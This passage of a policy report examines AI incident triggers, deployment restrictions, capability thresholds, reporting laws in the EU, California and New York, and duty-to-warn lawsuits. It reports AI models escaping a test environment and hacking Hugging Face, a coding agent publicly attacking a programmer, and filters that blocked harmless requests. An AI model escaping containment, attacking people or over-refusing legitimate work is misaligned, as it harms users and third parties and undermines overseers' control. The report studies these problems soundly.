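| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

Most of these figures come from a survey taken about three months after the payments. The last row comes from a smaller survey two months later and relies on people's memories. By then the difference in children's meals had disappeared, although adults in the paid households were still eating better.

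The study was not a randomised trial. The households with working accounts were slightly better educated and may have differed in other, unmeasured ways, although the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction were similar among people with no schooling. The study also compared cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing. Pople and colleagues found hints that each extra day of notice helped, but these were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The preparations are the best evidence for paying early, since people can't use money that arrives in October to move their goats in July. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, because only 60 per cent of the unpaid households reported receiving a warning.

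### The cost of a wrong trigger

If the flood hadn't come, the money would still have gone to very poor people, most of whom spent it on food. Pople and colleagues argue that forecasts for this river are so accurate that the scheme would have kept most of its value even if payments made without a flood did no good. They expect the case for early payment to be weaker where forecasts are less accurate.

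With a fixed budget, paying early is better when

q × (benefit of an early payment) > benefit of a late payment

where q is the share of triggers that a flood follows. If an early payment does twice as much good as a late one, the forecast has to be right more than half the time.

An AI company is in a worse position, because a mistaken restriction hurts people who rely on the model. Its triggers are also less accurate than a river forecast, and it has few past attacks to test them against. The earlier decision rule still applies, with c as the harm caused by a mistaken restriction. If restricting a model early instead of late prevents four times that much harm, early restriction is justified when the trigger is right more than 20 per cent of the time.

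False triggers also lead staff to ignore real ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for shutting a model down.

### Restricting a model

The ladder of responses described earlier applies to one user at a time. Sometimes a developer has to restrict the model for everyone, for example because a way to bypass its safeguards is spreading online. O'Brien and colleagues call such measures deployment corrections. The table lists the main ones and what legitimate users lose under each.

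| Measure | What the developer does | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters | Blocks more requests and answers on dangerous topics | The model refuses harmless questions |
| Usage limits | Caps the number of requests per hour | Large jobs take longer |
| Identity checks | Reserves some abilities for verified users | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people who can't prove who they are |
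| Removal of a capability | Retrains the model so that it no longer helps with a task | Worse help with related, useful work |
| Rollback | Replaces the model with an older version | Weaker answers, and software that stops working |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model offline | Loss of the whole service |

Filters can disrupt harmless use. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that sent requests on some topics to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests, and puts the share of sessions affected at under 5 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, found the range of biology questions that triggered them "sometimes comically" broad. But he defended the filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without them people would have had to use the weaker model all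 the time.

Filters can improve. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If so, around half of the earlier blocks inconvenienced people without improving safety.

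Identity checks exempt some users from the filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. This suits a university laboratory much better than a self-taught researcher, who has less to show a vetting team. An attacker could steal a verified customer's account, so Anthropic still has to monitor those accounts.

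Retraining a model to remove a dangerous capability may not remove it completely. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common training method only steers a model away from dangerous answers, so someone who finds the right prompt may still be able to get them. Retraining also takes time, and the developer then has to check that it hasn't caused new problems. In the meantime, a filter can protect people, as can a rollback to an older model that doesn't have the same weakness.

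Companies have withdrawn models quickly when few people depended on them. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Both had caused more embarrassment than danger. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer once other businesses have built products on a model, especially if customers would move to a less cautious competitor.

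A developer can solve much of this problem in advance by listing its safety-critical customers, agreeing with each on a backup, and writing contracts that allow sudden restrictions. An emergency service, for example, might switch to an older model, ordinary software or human operators. If customers have tested their backups, withdrawing access does less harm, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

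None of these measures can take back what a user already has. If someone has copied a pathogen design, closing their account only stops them from getting more help. Waiting can also make sense in some investigations, because an attacker who doesn't know the company has noticed may reveal accomplices or methods. This is reasonable with a fraud ring if the company can limit the losses, but it is a terrible choice when someone seems close to making a weapon.

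### Weights that anyone can download

All of this assumes the model runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model independently. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

The developer can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies users already have. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, and they don't have to install a safer version. The developer doesn't see their requests, so it loses the signals of misuse as well as the means to respond.

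When a model's weights are published, researchers can study them closely, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own machines, and no company can cut off anyone's access. But this also means the weights can't be recalled, so a trigger for an open model has to work before publication. A developer could, for example, offer the model through its own service for six months and publish the weights only if testers and investigators found no serious misuse. Six months may not be enough, since people keep finding new ways to make old models more capable.

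Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, someone leaks one company's model, and people use it to write prompts that get past a second company's filters. The second company has to withdraw its model, although the leak was not its fault. After a leak, most of the useful responses have to come from others, such as software maintainers who can fix flaws and DNA manufacturers who can check suspicious orders.

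### Acting on ambiguous test results

Tests often give no clear answer when a model is close to a danger threshold. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company didn't know whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but switched the safeguards on because it could no longer rule that out.

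Anthropic had chosen this course after releasing its previous model, when it decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next, most advanced model even if testing was incomplete. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were essential, and it wanted to start finding their faults. The safeguards included filters to block help with biological weapons, rewards for people who reported ways around them, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also said it might return to the lighter protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

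Uncertainty was enough to trigger the precaution here, whereas at the Challenger teleconference it had counted against caution. The precaution was also fairly easy to take, because the filters covered a narrow subject and Anthropic could still sell the model.

The table compares this decision with three from the second half of 2026.

| Date | Model | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
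| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out the weapons threshold | Switched on stronger safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | It could not rule out the top threshold for cyberattacks | Paused internal work that lacked stricter security |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model had passed the first biology threshold but probably not the second | Kept its existing biology safeguards |
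| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had still not passed the second biology threshold | Released it with filters that block less often |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models, a model passes the first biology threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It passes the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Mythos 5.1 was also more capable of cyberattacks than any other model Anthropic had released, and the company deliberately set the public version's filters to block some harmless cyber requests along with harmful ones.

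Uncertainty thus led to stronger safeguards in 2025 but did not do so for biology in September 2026. The two decisions may be consistent, since being unable to rule something out is different from thinking it unlikely. But outsiders can't tell how much doubt would trigger the next level.

Mowshowitz raises this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have reached that threshold. In one test, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to produce unaided what they produced with the model's help, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. None of the reports has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless somebody has written down beforehand whether 20 days or a score of 5 would be too much, each small increase is easy to accept, as NASA accepted a little more erosion after each flight.

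A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic argued that the problem required collective action. This argument has some merit, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Still, a commitment is a weak trigger if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Requiring several months' notice and published reasons would at least stop a company from rewriting a threshold in the week that a model reaches it.

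### Plans that have to fit together

Each company's plan may also fail because of what others do. Suppose attackers are using an AI model against hospitals. The developer plans to withdraw the model, while the hospitals' security firm plans to use the same model to find and repair the damage. Each plan is sensible on its own, but withdrawing the model would deprive the hospitals of their best defence.

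Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. The policies contain triggers, but these mostly cover one type of danger and the company's own next step. They offer little guidance if, for example, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. In a crisis, the people in charge would be discussing such problems for the first time or guessing at one another's intentions.

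Mengesha also argues that companies prepare too little for a joint response because preparing costs each of them money and limits its freedom, while the benefits go to everyone. Uncertainty adds another difficulty. In experiments on climate cooperation, people contributed less to avoiding a catastrophic threshold when they didn't know exactly where it was, even if they all wanted to avoid it, because they doubted that the others would contribute.

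His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, for which an independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had committed. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and conflicts. It could restrict access to the plans, since an attacker would find them useful. In the hospital example, the authority might ask the developer to keep the model available to the security firm.

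Companies with good plans could get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would make their promises more credible, but it would also give them a reason to set triggers so high or vague that they never have to act. The authority would have to judge the triggers as well as whether companies acted on them.

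Mengesha raises several objections himself. The scenarios may be too narrow to include the real emergency, or too broad to prepare for. Companies may file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and a complete set of filings may make everyone overconfident. Regulated companies could influence the choice of scenarios to play down certain threats, and officials could use that choice to expand their powers. Rival companies and countries will be reluctant to reveal their weaknesses.

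He replies that a few willing participants could begin without a global agreement, and that an imperfect registry now is better than waiting for a perfect one. The first point is convincing, since two organisations can discover a conflict between their plans without anyone else taking part. The second depends on whether participants treat their filings as drafts, because an early registry could be worse than none if it persuaded governments that the problem was under control.

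### China's four phases

China already has a general emergency system that it can apply to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency response into four phases, which the authorities have used for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

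Zhang and colleagues suggest what developers and officials could do in each phase.

| Phase | Examples for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set danger thresholds with safeguards for each; open channels between companies and government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend a dangerous model; report the incident |
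| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without blaming individuals; revise the safeguards; rehearse past incidents |

This model covers recovery and learning as well as prevention, and officials already know it from other emergencies. But the guidelines are not binding. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's current AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophes. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold.

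A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, comes close to this. Its "yellow lines" call for extra protection and oversight, and its "red lines" can stop a model's development or release. Like the two flood triggers in Bangladesh, the yellow lines allow preparation to start before anyone has to take the expensive step. Few Chinese developers publish enough for outsiders to know how close their models are to either line. In one survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 had published the results of their risk evaluations.

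### Exercises

Even the smallest version of Mengesha's registry includes regular tabletop exercises, in which the people named in a plan work through an invented emergency without touching the real systems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that staff also practise for dangers that no one has identified yet, using general rules on severity and whom to call.

Exercises are good at revealing mundane faults, such as an old telephone number or a deputy who lacks the password. These faults add up. If a plan needs five people within an hour and each has a 90 per cent chance of answering, the chance of reaching all five is only 59 per cent. If each has a deputy who is just as likely to answer, the chance of reaching someone for every role rises to 95 per cent. That chance would be lower on a public holiday, when the main contact and the deputy may both be away.

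The exercise should sometimes begin at night and without notice. It should also include a false alarm, so that staff practise standing down, restoring the service and apologising to customers. This would show the company how long it takes to undo a mistaken restriction, which it would not learn by rehearsing only real attacks.

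## Reporting laws and what regulators can do

Companies wrote most of the plans described so far and can change them, but reporting laws leave them less choice. The European Union and California already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply only to very large models. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while the two states set the threshold at 10²⁶.

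### What developers must report

The table compares the duties. The California column follows the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the bill behind it, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
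| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not yet in force |
| What to report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
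| How fast | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, as in California |
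| What the recipient may order | New safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Nothing | More reporting, but no halt to a dangerous model |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU deadlines given in days come from the Code, which developers can choose to sign. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but has more room to argue about what "undue delay" means.

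The two American deadlines also run from different moments. California's runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and New York's from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a company has good grounds for suspicion on day 1 but investigates for a month before concluding that the incident is real, it could still report on time in California but would be almost four weeks late in New York.

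The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it is not a general duty to warn the police about dangerous users. If a man tells a chatbot that he will shoot his colleagues tomorrow with his own rifle, the developer has nothing to report under either state's law. Nobody has stolen model weights, no model has escaped control, and his plan falls far short of the "catastrophic risk" threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

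The GTG-1002 attacks would probably not have qualified either, because people directed the campaign and no known damage comes near $1 billion. Most of these duties begin only after serious harm, so they help more with learning, the last step in the chain, than with early warning.

### A hack below the threshold

The first prominent test of the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law, involved the actions of AI models rather than misuse by a person. In July 2026, OpenAI found that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The state said the hack did not meet the threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

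California's governor, Gavin Newsom, then asked state agencies for proposals by 16 November. He wanted advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty and on requiring a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI also asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

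On the day of Newsom's deadline, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta used older, more general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI rules and from older systems in fields such as public health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight. A reviewer works through these in order.

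| Criterion | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause, and how sure is that? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody take a model's weights, or did a developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
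| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Do countries have to work together to contain it? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. A yes to criterion 3 leads directly to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

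The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each stage what evidence people would have had at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's cyber-espionage using Claude | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes of real people made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe harm when taken together |
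| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe harm when taken together |
| An AI coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its work | Alert | A wider risk, but no severe harm |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
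| OpenAI's decision not to alert the police before Tumbler Ridge | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Websites that fed Russian propaganda into AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The framework was reliable when an incident had a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI. It was less reliable for many small harms. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 of the deepfakes an hour at its peak, but one image alone might score only 2 or 3 for severity.

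Grouping the images under criterion 4 led to escalation, but the scoring was not straightforward. Escalation through criterion 5 requires level 4, and neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached that level in any single category of harm by the scale's written descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding these up. Treating the total as severe seems sensible, but it means the assessors relied partly on their own judgement where the criteria were supposed to decide.

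### Why the framework discarded Tumbler Ridge

"Discard" meant that the case needed no international response as an AI incident, because Gomez and colleagues saw ChatGPT as a possible way to detect the attacker, not as a cause of the attack. It did not mean that OpenAI had been right to keep quiet.

Rules on AI incidents cover harm that AI helps to cause. In this case an AI company was more like a witness. A company in that position can hold the best evidence of a coming attack and still have no AI incident to report, however well legislators define the term. A duty to warn about dangerous users would therefore need a separate legal basis, such as the duties many countries place on doctors or banks.

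The result also depends on facts that outsiders can't check. If the killer's conversations showed that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack, AI would be a possible cause and the case would meet the first criterion.

The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the questions. Help with such a weapon calls for immediate escalation, but the reviewer reaches the question about weapons only after accepting that AI played a part. Investigators will often be unsure whether it did in the first days, when a warning is most useful. Asking about weapons first would solve the problem, but it would also cause some false alarms about plots in which AI had no role.

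The researchers tested only ten incidents, chosen to cover different kinds of danger, so the three discards cannot be used to estimate how often such a framework fails. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently, and suggest that a wider range of people repeat the test as a tabletop exercise. They ran the incidents through their own framework, and their criticisms of the EU and California come from comparing that framework with the legal texts as of April 2026. The Hugging Face hack came later and supports one of those criticisms, that developers have to report too little before anyone is hurt.

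### How reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues describe four patterns in the rules that lead to under-detection. One is waiting for confirmed harm. In California, a developer whose model weights are stolen must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, but the developer usually can't see what the thieves do with the weights. The researchers would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The EU's Code comes closer because its deadlines cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights.

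Rules also miss incidents when they assess each one separately. SB 53 counts the deaths or damage from "a single incident". Suppose attackers use the same AI-run method on 30 hospitals and each loses $40 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but if lawyers treat the attacks as 30 incidents, none comes close to the threshold.

Some legal thresholds are hard to apply. Before a developer can report a violation of EU law that protects fundamental rights, it has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would violate each one, and work out how a violation would appear in its data. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below them.

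The EU's rules on computer failures in finance, known as DORA, lie between these extremes. Their thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two member states and losses above €100,000.

The last pattern is treating a continuing harm as an event. The psychological effects of chatbots, for example, have no clear beginning or end. If their existence is enough to trigger an alarm, the alarm never stops and people ignore it. Otherwise, regulators may never hear about a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people.

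Better triggers alone won't be enough, because a trigger needs an agreed definition of the harm, and both need data that somebody holds. For most kinds of incident, AI companies hold almost all the early data and have the least reason to report it. This is the researchers' main argument for making reporting compulsory.

### Alarms from health, finance and aviation

In public health, countries must report even a single case of a few listed diseases, including smallpox and SARS. A similar list for AI could include the theft of model weights and expert-level help with a biological weapon. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but two experts might disagree about whether a chatbot's answer gave a poisoner real help or just repeated a textbook, so the list would need examples as well as categories.

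DORA requires banks to group computer failures that have the same root cause. A regulator that receives reports from every developer could group AI incidents in the same way, and might notice that one trick had defeated the safeguards of four companies. California's office is well placed to do this, but it receives only incidents that are serious enough to report individually, so it will have very little to group.

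Aviation investigators study near misses as well as crashes, to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require near-miss reports. For AI misuse, a near miss might be a bomb plot that police stopped by chance, after the plotter got help from a chatbot without triggering any detector.

Fear of blame is an obstacle to disclosure. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that Bonta's lawsuit concerns a hack that OpenAI itself had disclosed. American aviation has a reasonable compromise, in which people suing over a crash can use the underlying facts as evidence but not the investigation board's conclusions. Airlines therefore have less to fear from a frank investigation, but careless ones can still lose in court.

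Ongoing harms need an alarm that responds to change. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a limit set in advance. Suppose an AI company confirms an average of 20 independent attempts a week to get help with one type of cyberattack. An alarm set to go off at 34 attempts in a week would do so by chance about once in seven years. If the true rate doubled to 40 a week, the alarm would go off in the first week about 85 per cent of the time. If the company monitored 50 types of misuse this way, it would get a false alarm roughly every seven weeks, which a small team could handle.

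Gomez and colleagues say companies would first have to agree on definitions, then measure continuously, and then set limits. Companies now publish occasional studies that use different categories. OpenAI counts users with signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic has looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic found a severe form in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

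A rate alarm could reveal that a new way around a model's safeguards was spreading, but it would not detect one person planning a shooting, because that person would add at most a few flags to a large weekly count.

### The Tarasoff ruling

American courts have made some professionals responsible for warning about dangerous people. Lior recounts that in 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

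Her family sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Warning the victim or calling the police may be enough, depending on the circumstances. Most American states now have some version of this duty.

Poddar's therapist had referred him to the police, but the referral failed because they released him. A duty modelled on the ruling could therefore require an AI company to do more than notify the police. The company might have to warn the intended victim, whom it may know only as "my ex" or "the guy at the gym".

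The argument for extending the duty to AI companies is that they also learn about serious threats and can act on them. Lior adds that giving a warning might be less of a problem for them than for therapists, who have strict duties of confidentiality. American AI companies face much weaker privacy rules. That makes a duty easier to impose, but it doesn't seem a good reason to reduce users' privacy further.

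But a chatbot company differs greatly from a therapist. A therapist sees dozens of patients, can ask them questions and is trained to judge their answers, while a company has hundreds of millions of users and judges a tiny fraction of them from text. Many violent messages also name no victim, whereas the ruling concerned a threat to one known woman. The duty may not save lives even among therapists, since Edwards found that homicides rose in states that required warnings.

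Lior proposes a narrow duty that would begin only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. It could apply first to the most serious and credible threats. Companies would not be liable for every message they missed among billions, but they would have a reason to have people review fewer cases, since the duty would not cover cases that no one had reviewed. Legislators could prevent that by also requiring human review of the most serious flags within a fixed time.

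### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A federal judge in California may soon have to decide how far the Tarasoff ruling reaches. The number of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge has grown from seven to 41, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The plaintiffs include victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. They say OpenAI should have called the police when two of its reviewers recommended it.

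Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies directly on Tarasoff. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the killer, and that OpenAI therefore had a duty similar to a therapist's.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the judge on 18 November to dismiss all 41 suits. They argue that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law and that they had no duty to warn anyone. They also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots just as it covers books and video games.

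The point about licences is strong as a reading of the existing rule, but it does not explain why the rule should stop there. California's legislature has narrowed therapists' own liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against reasonably identifiable victims, so even a therapist might not have been liable for failing to warn about a patient's general fascination with shootings. The free-speech argument is a natural defence to a complaint about what ChatGPT told the killer, but it seems weaker against the failure-to-warn claim, which is about OpenAI not telling the police.

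OpenAI had earlier argued that British Columbia was the more suitable place for the cases. The families answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than compensation for funeral costs. The choice of court could therefore determine how much the company has to pay for a missed warning, which affects how strong a reason it has to refer future ones.

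At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so a dismissal would not mean that OpenAI had made a good decision. If the suits continue, they might reveal the internal criteria and messages that outsiders need to evaluate that decision. OpenAI is trying to keep thousands of the killer's messages with ChatGPT sealed. Privacy is a fair reason to seal them, but they could show whether the chatbot played any part in the attack.

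### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. According to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), operators of large chatbot services would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence or self-harm, and take emergency measures in a crisis. They would also have to publish a digital safety plan and disclose the reports they receive of harmful content or behaviour and what they did about each one.

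A new Digital Safety Commission could demand documents, summon witnesses and issue orders with the force of a court order. Fines could reach 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. But Torys lists no level of evidence at which an operator would have to call the police. The safety plans would be a natural place for operators to disclose their referral thresholds, and the Commission's rules could specify how much detail they must give.

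British Columbia's attorney general has asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, as reported in The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Criminal penalties for missing a threat would encourage over-reporting even more than fines do, so such a law would have to be limited to very clear cases.

Canadian law already has a test that could serve as a starting point. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist examined a man for his defence lawyer and learned that the man planned to kill women in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to break confidentiality because there was a clear risk to an identifiable group, the likely harm was death or serious injury, and the danger was imminent. The decision permits a warning but does not require one, whereas a compulsory threshold for AI companies would require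 them to report in similar circumstances.

Companies could apply the same legal threshold differently. One company's reviewers may call a threat "credible" at a 2 per cent chance of violence and another's at 40 per cent. A regulator could measure these differences by giving every company the same 50 invented case files and comparing which ones they would refer. This would cost little and expose no real user's conversations. It would also show whether a legal threshold had changed which cases companies refer.

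### Who can act on a report

California's developers file their reports through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which the public can also use. Under the statute, a report includes the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. Its strongest power is to pass a report to someone else, such as the governor or a federal agency.

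SB 53 gives Cal OES no authority to demand a company's logs or order a pause. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and only through the courts. This helps explain why Bonta turned to nuisance and unfair competition laws. The suit, described in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), asks a court to make OpenAI change its practices, but Bonta filed it about four months after the hack. He also says that OpenAI failed to give details of dozens of other incidents.

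New York's office will be better placed to get such details. It has broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill specifically allows the office to consider requiring information after an incident. Large developers will fund the office through a levy, so its budget will depend less on the legislature.

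But its sanctions are weak. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share to operate in New York, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can ask for information, test a model, and request that a developer restrict or withdraw it, and it can fine developers that refuse. These powers are better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than to stopping a threat within a week, because officials have to build a case first. The AI Office, which does this work, had little more than 125 staff in 2025 for all its tasks.

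President Trump's administration could weaken the state laws before they have much effect. DWT notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main bills in Congress, none of them law, that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of a problem without waiting for a report. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

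The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives officials no new legal power to stop a model. But Reuters reported that six companies have agreed under it to hire outside auditors by the end of December. These auditors may find warnings that the companies have not passed on. California has also adopted two laws that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

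A wider reporting duty need not overwhelm regulators. Bonta put the number of known incidents at 80. If five companies each reported 80 incidents a year and an analyst spent two days on every report, the work would take fewer than four people. Keeping one person on duty day and night would take about five more.

Finding people with the right skills may be harder than paying for them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's contributors has since joined Cal OES, but another went to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

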